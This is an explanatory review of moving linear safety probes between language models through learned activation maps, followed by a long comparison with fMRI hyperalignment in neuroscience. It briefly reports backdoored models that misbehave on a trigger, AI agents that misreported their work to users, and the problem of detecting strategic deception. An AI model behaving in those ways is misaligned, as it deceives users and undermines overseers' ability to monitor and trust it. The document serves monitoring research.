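# Transferring safety probes between language models through shared representational spaces

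## What is a safety probe, and why move it to another model?

A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activity to estimate whether something concerning is happening, such as a user asking for help with a weapon or the model being about to give a wrong answer. Developers train a probe on the internals of one model, and it usually works only on that model. Probe transfer is the attempt to reuse the probe on a different model by learning a map between the two models' internal spaces. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to read one person's brain activity with a decoder trained on other people's. Machine-learning researchers have also compared, joined and steered networks through their internal spaces, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. It is unclear how far all this work supports moving a safety probe between models.

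### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. The vector after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied models with widths from 3,584 to 5,120.

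A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space. The score rises as h moves along that direction and stays the same when h moves at right angles to it. To use the score as an alarm, a developer picks a threshold.

Training requires labelled examples. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that deliberately uses the same alarming words in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is labelled safe and "How can I kill a person?" is labelled unsafe. Tsatsos ran each prompt through the model, took the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens. He then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for finding the w and b that best separate two labelled classes. Classifying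 a new prompt requires only one extra multiplication of two vectors, because the model computes the activations anyway.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A harmful request with activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and a harmless one at (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags only the harmful request.

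The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained separate probes on nine models to detect harmful prompts. The best single-layer probes averaged an AUROC of 0.941 overall and 0.868 on the three hardest of the seven benchmarks.

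### What developers use probes for

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built large test sets for six concepts: the truth of a statement, sycophancy (siding with a user's false claim), content policy violations, general harm, jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse) and prompt injection (a request hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page). Other probes target the model's own behaviour. Anthropic trained "defection probes" on models with a planted backdoor, which makes them misbehave only when a trigger appears. The probes predicted this misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

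Some probes already run on live traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used about a fortieth of the computation of the team's earlier single-classifier design. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company had since turned to probes against cyber misuse as well, and SC Media describes the same two-stage arrangement in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable model.

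Google DeepMind also runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), whose findings shaped those probes, describes probes trained to spot prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so a probe can fail even on the model it was trained on when the inputs change.

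### Why a direction from one model means nothing in another

The most obvious obstacle is width. A probe with 3,584 weights has no defined score on an activation with 4,096 numbers.

Equal widths would not help much, because the coordinates are arbitrary. In the toy example, a second model might compute the same two quantities but store them in the opposite order. The harmful request would then be at (0.5, 1.5) and score −1.5, while the harmless one would be at (1, 0.5) and score 0.5. The probe would rank the two prompts backwards, even though both models hold the same information.

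Real models can differ by far more than a swap. At its last layer, a model multiplies the activation h by a readout matrix Λ to get a score for every possible next token. Replacing h with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, and Λ with ΛM⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. Training on outputs alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves the converse, that under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs must have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. This is the main theoretical reason to hope that a simple map could transfer a probe between models. The support it gives is modest, because the exact result covers the last layer of models that behave identically, while safety probes often read middle layers and two separately trained models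 never behave identically.

Differences in tokenizers and depth also make it harder to move a probe between models. One model may treat a word as a single token where another splits it in two, so the twelfth activation in one may not correspond to the twelfth in the other. Researchers often avoid this problem by using only the last token of a prompt. Models also differ in their number of layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with between 16 and 36 layers, and a probe trained at layer 20 of one has no predetermined matching layer in another.

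A probe can work unchanged on another model when developers have trained both from a common base, because such models inherit the base's width, tokenizer and most of its coordinates. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. The recipe for Anthropic's defection probes worked on several base models when researchers refitted the probes in each, but according to Tsatsos, the fitted directions transferred only between backdoored models with the same base. A learned map is meant for the harder case, in which the two models have different bases.

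### Reasons for moving a probe

The practical reason to move a probe is to save work. Wu and Wei point out that each new model needs a new probe, with new labels and a new choice of probe design. New models also arrive quickly; each of Tsatsos's four base models had at least two successors within months. A map between an old model and a new one could in principle transfer all of a developer's probes at once, soon after the new model's release.

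It is less clear how much work this saves. A prompt's toxicity doesn't depend on which model reads it, so a developer who has kept the labelled prompts can run them through the new model and train a fresh probe. Larger models also need fewer labels. On truth judgements, the smallest Qwen2.5 model Wu and Wei tested (0.5 billion parameters) needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best attainable score, and the largest (72 billion) needed 240. Transfer can still help where labelled text is scarce. Lee and Kondor's transferred probes for toxicity and sentiment, which used no labels on the target model, matched or beat fresh probes trained on 500 labels.

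The argument is much stronger for concepts where there are no trustworthy labels for the new model, and the main example is the model's own deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may do so only by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything false. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and a prompt meant to induce lying may instead change what the model takes to be true.

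A probe from an older, better understood model would be valuable here if such a model existed. Researchers can plant a behaviour in a source model so that they know when it occurs, as with the backdoored models, but Smith and colleagues doubt that this kind of planted behaviour is strategic deception either. Deception may also not be a single concept. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing in hindsight the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. Transfer is attractive because labels are scarce, but if researchers can't tell when the new model is deceiving, they can't measure whether the transferred probe catches it.

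### The standard experiment

Where labels do exist, nearly every test of transfer has the same form. Researchers train the probe on the source model and move it to the target model. (Some papers, including the one by Sudakov and colleagues, swap the two terms.) The steps are as follows.

1. Train a probe on the source model with labelled text.
2. Run unlabelled text through both models and record the paired activations.
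3. Fit an alignment map, a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same text.
4. Apply the source probe to the target model through the map.
5. Score the result on labelled text held out from training, and compare it with a native probe, which is a probe trained directly on the target.

The target model's labels are used only at the last step, to score the probe. Lee and Kondor transferred probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to several models, including Mistral-7B, which a different company developed. As a control, they also tried an untrained network with random weights.

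| Concept | AUROC on the source (Qwen) | Carried to Mistral | Carried to the untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

With the same pair of models and the same method, the sentiment probe transferred almost intact, but the jailbreaking probe mostly did not. A good result for one concept is therefore weak evidence that another will transfer well. In the last column, an untrained network reached 0.632 on harmful content, so part of the harmful-content score requires no learned understanding of the text.

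The scores in the source column are not native scores, since they describe the probe on the model it came from. To judge how much survives the move, the right comparison is with a native probe on the target, and a convenient summary is the share kept:

share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

If a transferred probe scores 0.90 and a native probe scores 0.97, the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or about 85%, of the native probe's performance above chance. The calculation subtracts 0.5 from each score because random guessing would score 0.5. Without that step, the ratio would be 93%, and a transferred probe that did no better than guessing would still appear to keep 52%. The share can also understate how much was lost. In the same example, the transferred probe misranks 10% of positive-negative pairs, more than three times the native probe's 3%, and its performance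 may be worse still at the strict thresholds that live monitoring requires.

### Text properties and model-state properties

The concepts in the table are all text properties, meaning they describe the text itself. Whether a comment is toxic does not depend on which model reads it, so the source and target models share every label. A model-state property describes the model reading the text, such as whether it is about to answer wrongly or is trying to mislead, so the same input can have different labels for different models.

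You can't tell from a concept's name which kind it is. Wu and Wei's sycophancy set consists of scripted conversations in which an assistant agrees with a claim, and the label records whether the claim is false. The model under study only reads these conversations and is not being sycophantic itself. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of AI agents that had misreported their work to users, replayed them through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The labels record what the original agents did, while GLM only read the transcripts. Such a probe can only pick up information from the record of what an agent did and said, because it has no access to the internal state of the agent that did the deceiving.

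Probes for correctness show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. The other model's activations worked about as well overall, seemingly because models find the same questions hard. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When the researchers kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that early in a model's reasoning, its internal states add little to what question difficulty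 already predicts about success across different questions, though they still help distinguish between two answers to the same question.

Success with toxicity therefore does not establish success with deception. An alignment map is fitted to two models' activations on the same text, so it captures what those activations have in common. That may be all a probe needs to detect a property of the text. But anything specific to the target's own state has no counterpart in the source, and the fit can treat it as noise. A transferred correctness probe could lose all of that information and still score well by recognising hard questions. A fair test would concentrate on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Correctness suits this test better than deception does, because an answer key is enough to label the answers. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes for wrong answers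 to trivia questions among their seven models, and their best method reached average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69. Those scores cover all the questions, including the many on which the models probably agree, so even this modest signal may partly reflect question difficulty.

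## How does a probe pass through a map between two models?

A map from the target model's activations to the source model's lets a developer estimate what the source would have computed on each new prompt, then apply the old probe to that estimate. If the probe and the map are both linear, they can be multiplied into a single new probe on the target, so the developer doesn't have to run the map on live traffic. It is easy to make a mistake in this step because a computer stores a probe and a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) in the same form, but they transfer between models by different rules.

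### Fitting the map

Write s for the source's activation on a text and t for the target's activation on the same text. An affine map is a matrix plus a constant shift, and there is one in each direction:

t ≈ F s + f (source to target)

s ≈ G t + g (target to source)

With a source width of 4,096 and a target width of 5,120, each matrix has about 21 million entries. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, without concept labels. Plain least squares is risky at this size. If the coordinates outnumber the texts, infinitely many matrices fit the pairs perfectly. Even when there are more texts than coordinates, correlated coordinates make the fitted matrix unstable.

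Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large entries. To fit G and g, it minimises

sumᵢ ‖sᵢ − G tᵢ − g‖² + α‖G‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error over all the texts. The second is the sum of the squared entries of G, multiplied by α, which the researcher chooses. The shift g is not penalized, which is the usual convention according to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024).

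To solve it, subtract the average activations s̄ and t̄ and put the centred activations side by side as the columns of two matrices, S and T. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives G(TTᵀ + αI) = STᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and so

G = STᵀ(TTᵀ + αI)⁻¹, g = s̄ − G t̄

Another textbook, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), proves that the inverse exists for any α above zero, even when there are more coordinates than texts. Swapping the roles of the two models gives F and f. Sadeghi and Becker chose α by checking the prediction error on 3,200 additional texts.

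The penalty shrinks some directions more than others. The supplement to *CAST* (2026), a paper on extending classifiers to new classes, derives the amount for each direction. If the input activations have total squared variation σ² along a principal direction, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient there by σ²/(σ² + α). With α = 1, a direction with σ² = 9 keeps 90% of its coefficient and one with σ² = 0.1 keeps 9%. Directions along which the activations barely varied in the fitting text therefore almost drop out of the map.

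### One rule for probes, another for steering vectors

A source probe computes w · s + b. Replacing s by its estimate from the target gives

w · (G t + g) + b = (Gᵀw) · t + (b + w · g)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the target. Its weights are Gᵀw, the transpose of the target-to-source matrix applied to the source probe's weights, and its constant includes the effect of the map's shift. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule. At the widths above, the folded probe needs 5,120 multiplications per activation, while mapping each activation first would need 21 million.

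A steering vector δ maps forward through F alone, because the shift f cancels. Adding δ to the source model's activation s gives s + δ. The forward map sends s to F s + f and s + δ to F s + F δ + f, which differ by F δ.

Chen and colleagues also transfer sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into many features and then rebuild the activation from them. The weights that detect features follow the same rule as probes, with the map's shift folded into the detection biases. The weights that rebuild the activation follow the same rule as steering vectors.

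A two-coordinate example shows how the wrong rule produces the wrong probe. Suppose the target has the activation (10·a₁, a₂) wherever the source has (a₁, a₂), and the source probe is (1, 1) with no constant. The target-to-source map divides the first coordinate by ten, so the correct transferred probe is (0.1, 1). Treating the probe as a steering vector applies the forward map instead, which multiplies the first coordinate by ten and gives the incorrect probe (10, 1).

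| Source activation | Target activation | Source score | Score with (0.1, 1) | Score with (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correct probe reproduces the source scores exactly, and the wrong one reverses their ranking. Probe weights behave like prices per unit of length. If a shop switches from centimetres to millimetres, the number for each length becomes ten times larger, so the price per unit must fall to a tenth to keep the bill the same.

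For steering, the correct target vector is (10, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the source activation (1, 0) gives (2, 1), which maps to (20, 1) in the target. Adding (10, 1) to (10, 0), the target counterpart of (1, 0), gives the same result. Adding (0.1, 1) instead would give (10.1, 1), which corresponds to (1.01, 1) in the source, so the first source coordinate would increase by only 0.01 instead of 1.

The mistake can matter as much in real models. Sadeghi and Becker deliberately moved probes by the steering rule, and the probes moved into Google's Gemma beat chance by less than a fifth as much as the native probe did.

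Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe in general terms how displacements and probes transform differently. If an invertible change of coordinates sends an activation h to Ah plus a shift, a displacement v becomes Av, while probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw, the transposed inverse of A applied to w. They prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that stays consistent under all such changes is the one that sends every probe to zero. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, accordingly call it a "type mismatch" to steer by adding a probe's weights to an activation.

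The rule for transferring a vector to another model depends on how the vector is used, not on how it was computed. Many researchers use the mean difference (the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it) both to detect the concept and to steer. They need Gᵀ to transfer it for detection and F to transfer it for steering.

### The shift and the threshold

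The map's shift adds the same constant to every probe score. This doesn't change AUROC, so papers that report only AUROC can leave the shift out. An alarm with a fixed threshold has to include it, because the shift can change which scores cross the threshold.

Suppose the target in the example also adds 5 to its first coordinate, giving (10·a₁ + 5, a₂). The correct probe is then 0.1·t₁ + t₂ − 0.5, which still scores the two points 1 and 2. Without the −0.5, the scores would be 1.5 and 2.5. A threshold of 1.25, which flags only the second point on the source, would then flag both on the target. AUROC would be unchanged because the points keep the same order.

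Even if the probe keeps its constant, an imperfect map narrows the spread of its scores, because regression predictions vary less than the quantity they predict. If the target's activations explain half the variance of the source probe's scores, the transferred scores have about 71% of the original standard deviation. A threshold two standard deviations above the source's average score then lies 2.8 standard deviations above the transferred average. For normally distributed scores, the share of texts that trigger the alarm falls from about 2.3% to 0.2%. A developer can correct for this without labels by running ordinary text through the target and adjusting the threshold until the alarm rate matches the source's. Even then, the transferred probe may flag the wrong texts.

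### Rotations, where the two rules agree

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment restricts the map to a rotation, with reflection allowed. For models of equal width, it looks for the matrix Q that minimises

sumᵢ ‖tᵢ − Q sᵢ‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

with both sets of activations centred. A rotation doesn't change the length of sᵢ, so expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on Q, and the task is to make the rotated source activations point the same way as the target ones as far as possible. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Applied to the cross-covariance, it gives TSᵀ = UDVᵀ, and the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, which leaves out the stretch D. *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits this solution to Schönemann in 1966, and restores the averages afterwards by adding the target's mean to the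 rotated, centred activation.

For a Procrustes map Q, the reverse map is Qᵀ. The probe rule then gives (Qᵀ)ᵀw = Qw, which is the same result as the steering rule, so either rule works.

However, the agreement does not make the answer right, because a rotation cannot undo a stretch. In the stretched example, if a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated, the best rotation leaves the axes unchanged. The probe stays at (1, 1) and scores the two target points 10 and 2, which is still the wrong order.

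The case for accepting this restriction comes from work on translation. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) argued in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* that if a matrix W maps English word vectors to Italian ones, then Wᵀ should map Italian back to English, and a word mapped there and back should return to its original vector. This requires WᵀW = I. Rotations seem to help most when the word pairs are poor. With a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs, the rotation found the right Italian word 36.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for unrestricted least squares. With a crude dictionary of strings spelled the same in both languages, their full method reached 40%, compared with 1% for least squares, though it also changed how the nearest word was looked up.

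But the translation argument assumes word vectors where only angles carry meaning. This may not hold for a language model's activations, which can encode the same information in stretched coordinates. Still, Sadeghi and Becker found that a Procrustes map transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in ten of twelve cases, so the stretching between real models may often do little harm to a probe.

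*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths among the requirements of Procrustes, but Sadeghi and Becker work around this by keeping only as many singular directions as the narrower model has coordinates, which gives a rectangular Q. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses a similar construction to carry fine-tuning changes between models and limits the transfer to the subspace the two models share.

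### Why the fitted maps are not inverses

If two models have different widths, a map fitted in one direction can't be inverted to go in the other, because a rectangular matrix has no inverse. Going from 5,120 coordinates down to 4,096 and back up loses at least 1,024 dimensions, however good the fit.

Inverting the map is also a problem when the two models have equal widths. Suppose each model's activation is a single number with variance 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction of either number is 0.8 times the other, so a round trip multiplies by 0.64. Inverting the forward map would mean multiplying by 1.25 instead, which would raise the mean squared error in predicting the source from 0.36 to 0.56. With thousands of coordinates, the directions that the map predicts worst are the ones the inverse inflates most, and a probe carried through the inverse would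 pick up that noise.

Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit the two maps separately, whereas Chen and colleagues train them together with a penalty on round-trip errors.

### What a transferred probe cannot detect

The closed form for G allows a useful rearrangement. The transferred weights are

Gᵀw = (TTᵀ + αI)⁻¹T(Sᵀw)

and Sᵀw is just the list of the source probe's scores on the unlabelled texts, minus their average. So the transferred probe is exactly what a developer would get by scoring those texts with the source probe and then training a ridge regression on the target to imitate the scores. For a single probe, there's no need to fit the 21-million-entry matrix at all.

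The transferred probe gives weight to anything specific to the target model's own state, such as a plan to mislead the user, only to the extent that it helps predict the source probe's scores on the text used to fit the map. The transferred probe also copies the source probe's faults, so if the source probe reacts to alarming words, the transferred one will tend to as well.

If two target activations t and t′ give the same predicted source activation (Gt = Gt′), every transferred probe scores them equally, even if a native probe could tell them apart. Such pairs must exist when the target is the wider model. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their transferred autoencoders, which can only detect features within a subspace whose dimension equals the smaller model's width.

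Lee and Kondor deliberately restrict the map further. They start with a bank of source probes, discard every direction that affects none of the probes' outputs, and align only the remaining directions. This does not reduce performance for concepts in the bank. In one test, toxicity detection reached an AUROC of 0.938 on Mistral with either the narrow map or a full one, as the imitation argument would suggest. For privacy violations, which were not in that bank, the narrow map reached 0.677 and the full map 0.929.

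Lee and Kondor count the drop as an advantage because it shows a developer that the bank does not cover the concept, which the full map does not reveal. But the drop is little evidence about whether the target represents privacy violations in a form a probe could use, and the full map's score suggests that it does.

### The best detector is not the mean difference

The mean difference (Δμ) is the simplest direction that separates two classes, but it ignores how much examples vary within each class. Suppose the class means differ by 2 on each of two coordinates, so Δμ = (2, 2), and the variance within each class is 16 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The first coordinate is then mostly noise, and a good detector should rely on the second.

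The Fisher discriminant does this by multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ, the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, and vary together, among examples of the same class. Sadeghi and Becker use a family of directions that connects it to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w(λ) points along Δμ. When λ is close to zero, the covariance has its full effect. A natural midpoint is τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 8.5 here. If both classes follow normal distributions, the example gives:

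| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (1, 16) | 0.93 |
| 8.5 (τ) | (1, 2.6) | 0.86 |
| very large (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 0.75 |

Here λ = 0 is best because the covariance is known exactly. In a language model, researchers estimate it from fewer labelled examples than there are coordinates, so the sample has no within-class variation in some directions. As λ approaches zero, the formula puts all its weight on those directions, and the result is no longer the Fisher discriminant. This is a reason to expect the probe to work best on new examples at an intermediate λ, and Sadeghi and Becker found the peak near τ.

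The mean difference is still a natural choice for steering, since adding it to the average negative example gives the average positive one. A push along (1, 16) would change the second coordinate 16 times as much as the first. We would need experiments to tell whether the mean difference also changes behaviour best.

A probe can also keep working when the mean difference rotates between models, as happened in the successor models that Tsatsos tested. In the distilled successors, the rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but the probes kept 88% to 98% of it.

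The two ends of the family, the mean difference Δμ and the Fisher weights, follow different transfer rules. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold, as before, changes Δμ to (20, 2) and the variances to 1,600 and 1. The Fisher weights change from (0.125, 2) to (0.0125, 2). The first weight falls tenfold, as the probe rule requires, while the first entry of Δμ rises tenfold, as the steering rule requires.

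Between the ends, neither rule holds exactly, because the term λI treats all coordinates alike whatever their scale. Yao and colleagues note the same problem for any probe trained with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. Even a perfect map then fails to reproduce the native probe. In the stretched example, a source probe trained at λ = τ keeps its AUROC of 0.86 after transfer, but a native probe trained at the target's own τ reaches only 0.64, because the stretched, noisy coordinate dominates it. A transferred probe may therefore beat the native one simply because the native probe was badly scaled. Standardising each coordinate before training, as Tsatsos did, removes the problem in this example, but not when the map also mixes coordinates.

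## How is one brain read with a decoder trained on other brains?

Neuroscientists have transferred decoders between brains since at least 2011, when James Haxby's group introduced hyperalignment. A decoder does for a brain roughly what a probe does for a language model. A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, and records one number for each voxel, a cube of tissue two or three millimetres wide. The numbers from one region at one moment form a vector. A decoder is a classifier that predicts from this vector what the person is seeing, hearing or doing. Training a decoder can take many hours of scanning, so researchers would like to reuse decoders trained on other people.

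### Why matching the anatomy is not enough

The obvious way to match one brain to another is by anatomy. Software can warp each person's brain scan to a standard template, so that a given coordinate refers to roughly the same place in everyone. This alignment works well for large regions but fails for the fine patterns of activity within them, which vary from person to person even when they carry the same information.

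Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby (2018), in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*, measured how much detail anatomical alignment misses. For each point on the cortex, they computed a connectivity profile, which lists how strongly activity at that point correlates with activity in other parts of the brain. They then compared the profiles of different people. If anatomical alignment matched people voxel by voxel, a point's profile in one brain should be more similar to the profile at the same point in other brains than to the profile 3 mm away in those brains. With anatomical alignment, the correlation between profiles was only 0.005 lower for the neighbouring point than for the same point. After hyperalignment, it was 0.21 lower.

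People do share the relations among their response patterns. If one person's responses to a dog and a cat are close together and far from the response to a house, the same tends to be true of other people. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) defines the information in a brain region as these distances and reports that they are very similar across brains. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it should be possible to rotate one person's patterns onto another's without altering the information in either.

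### Hyperalignment, step by step

Everyone watches the same film in the scanner. For person i, the recording is a matrix Bᵢ with one row per time point and one column per voxel. Row 500 holds each person's response to the same moment of the film, so the rows are paired in the same way as two models' activations on the same text. Hyperalignment looks for one rotation Rᵢ per person (reflection allowed) and a common template M:

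minimise sumᵢ ‖Bᵢ Rᵢ − M‖², subject to RᵢᵀRᵢ = I, with M = (1/N) sumᵢ Bᵢ Rᵢ

N is the number of people, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is generalised Procrustes analysis, the many-person version of the Procrustes problem in the previous section. Without the constraint, setting every Rᵢ to zero would give a perfect but useless fit.

The algorithm alternates between solving for the rotations and updating M. With M fixed, finding each Rᵢ is an ordinary Procrustes problem. The best M for those rotations is then the average of the rotated data. The first three steps here follow the usual order for building the template, as described in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*.

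1. Choose one person arbitrarily as the reference, and rotate a second person's data onto it.
2. Average the result with the reference, rotate the next person onto that average, and continue until everyone is included.
3. Rotate everyone again onto the resulting template, and average once more to get the final one.
4. Apply each person's rotation to recordings that played no part in fitting it.
5. Train a decoder on the rotated data of everyone except one person, and test it on that person.

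To cover the whole cortex, Haxby and colleagues fit the rotations in small overlapping patches and add them into one large matrix. As a result, a voxel's signal can be combined only with signals from nearby voxels.

Guntupalli and colleagues tested hyperalignment on 11 people who had watched a full-length film. They fitted the alignment on responses to one half of the film. For the other half, they tried to identify which 15-second segment a person was watching by comparing that person's brain activity with everyone else's. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Haxby and colleagues report that average accuracy across brain regions was 1.0% with anatomical alignment and 13.7% with hyperalignment. The test has no natural within-person benchmark because each person saw the film only once, leaving no second response to compare with the first.

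Kilmarx, Oblak and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation*, scanned 17 healthy people while they pressed with one of four fingers. Decoders trained on other people identified the finger 88.8% of the time after hyperalignment and 46.0% of the time after anatomical alignment. Decoders trained on the person's own data reached 94.7%, and guessing would give 25%. The hyperaligned decoders therefore kept 92% of the within-person decoders' advantage over guessing, and the anatomically aligned decoders kept 30%.

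That 92% is a somewhat optimistic guide to probe transfer. Procrustes needs paired rows, and there was no film to provide them, so presses of the same finger were paired instead. The alignment was therefore fitted using the same categories that the decoder later had to distinguish, whereas a map between language models is usually fitted on unlabelled text alone.

Kilmarx and colleagues also added each person to a template built from the other 16. Accuracy did not differ significantly from when the template included that person's data, and using more than two runs of 20 presses did not significantly improve it. Adding a person to an existing template is like adding a new model to an existing shared space.

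Jeganathan, Paton and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data*, found that with other data it does matter whether the template includes the people being aligned. They aligned people using an hour of film, then decoded which of 18 tasks each person was doing. Accuracy was higher when those people had also contributed to the template. The reason seems to be that a person's voxels correlate with a template that contains their own data, which biases the fitted rotation towards leaving every voxel where it is. The resulting alignment would then be partly anatomical, which helped decoding in this case.

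They then deliberately blended functional and anatomical alignment by rotating each person's data onto a weighted average of the template and that person's own data. In the 20 people used to choose the weight, accuracy was 85.6% with functional alignment alone, 87.2% with anatomical alignment alone and 93.6% with an equal mix. The mix was also more accurate than either method alone in three other groups. Anatomical alignment probably did so well because tasks such as moving the left hand and looking at faces activate different regions, so a decoder doesn't need much fine detail to tell them apart.

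### What other maps allow

A rotation keeps all of a person's dimensions, including the noisy ones. The shared response model keeps only a few. It approximates each person's data as

Bᵢ ≈ S Wᵢᵀ, with WᵢᵀWᵢ = I

where S holds the time courses of k shared features and Wᵢ records how person i's voxels express them. Kumar, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *BrainIAK*, explain that each feature is a weighted sum of many voxels, and that a new recording enters the shared space through the same weights. With k much smaller than the number of voxels, the model removes a lot of noise. It also removes anything that the k features don't capture, and no decoder in the shared space can recover it.

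Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of voxels in one brain and a weighted sum in another that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs the same way. Unlike a rotation, it can stretch some directions and shrink others. Haxby and colleagues report that the unrestricted version does worse than methods that preserve distances, apparently because it is too flexible. A regularised version that stays close to a rotation does slightly better than a strict rotation.

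Ridge regression gives the map still more freedom. It predicts each voxel in one brain as a weighted sum of all the voxels in the other, with the penalty on large weights described in the previous section. In *Through their eyes*, Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues (2024) trained an image decoder on one person's responses to 8,859 images, then used ridge regression to map three other people's activity into that person's space, using up to 952 images that everyone had seen. Ridge beat both hyperalignment and anatomical alignment, and with all 952 images the decoder performed about as well on the mapped activity as on activity from the person it was trained on. However, they computed their scores on the same 952 images. The decoder was not trained on those images, but the map was fitted to both people's responses to them, so the comparison probably overstates how well the map works on new images.

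Optimal transport works differently, by matching voxels. It starts from a cost Cᵢⱼ for pairing voxel i in one brain with voxel j in the other, which is low when the two respond alike, and finds a table of non-negative weights Pᵢⱼ that minimises

sumᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε sumᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (log Pᵢⱼ − 1)

while giving every voxel the same total weight. The second term spreads the weight over several partners, and ε sets how widely. Each converted voxel is then an average of voxels in the other brain. Such a map can rearrange and blur a pattern, but it can't subtract one voxel from another or reverse a sign, as a rotation can.

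Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026), in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, add a second penalty for pairing voxels that lie far apart on the cortex. They tested their method, SpectralOT, on three people by training a decoder to recognise 27 categories of object from one person's brain activity and applying it to another's. Accuracy averaged 14.0%, compared with 12.1% for anatomical alignment, 10.8% for an older transport method called FUGW, and 3.7% for guessing. In an experiment with 13 people, both transport methods beat anatomical alignment and did not differ significantly from each other.

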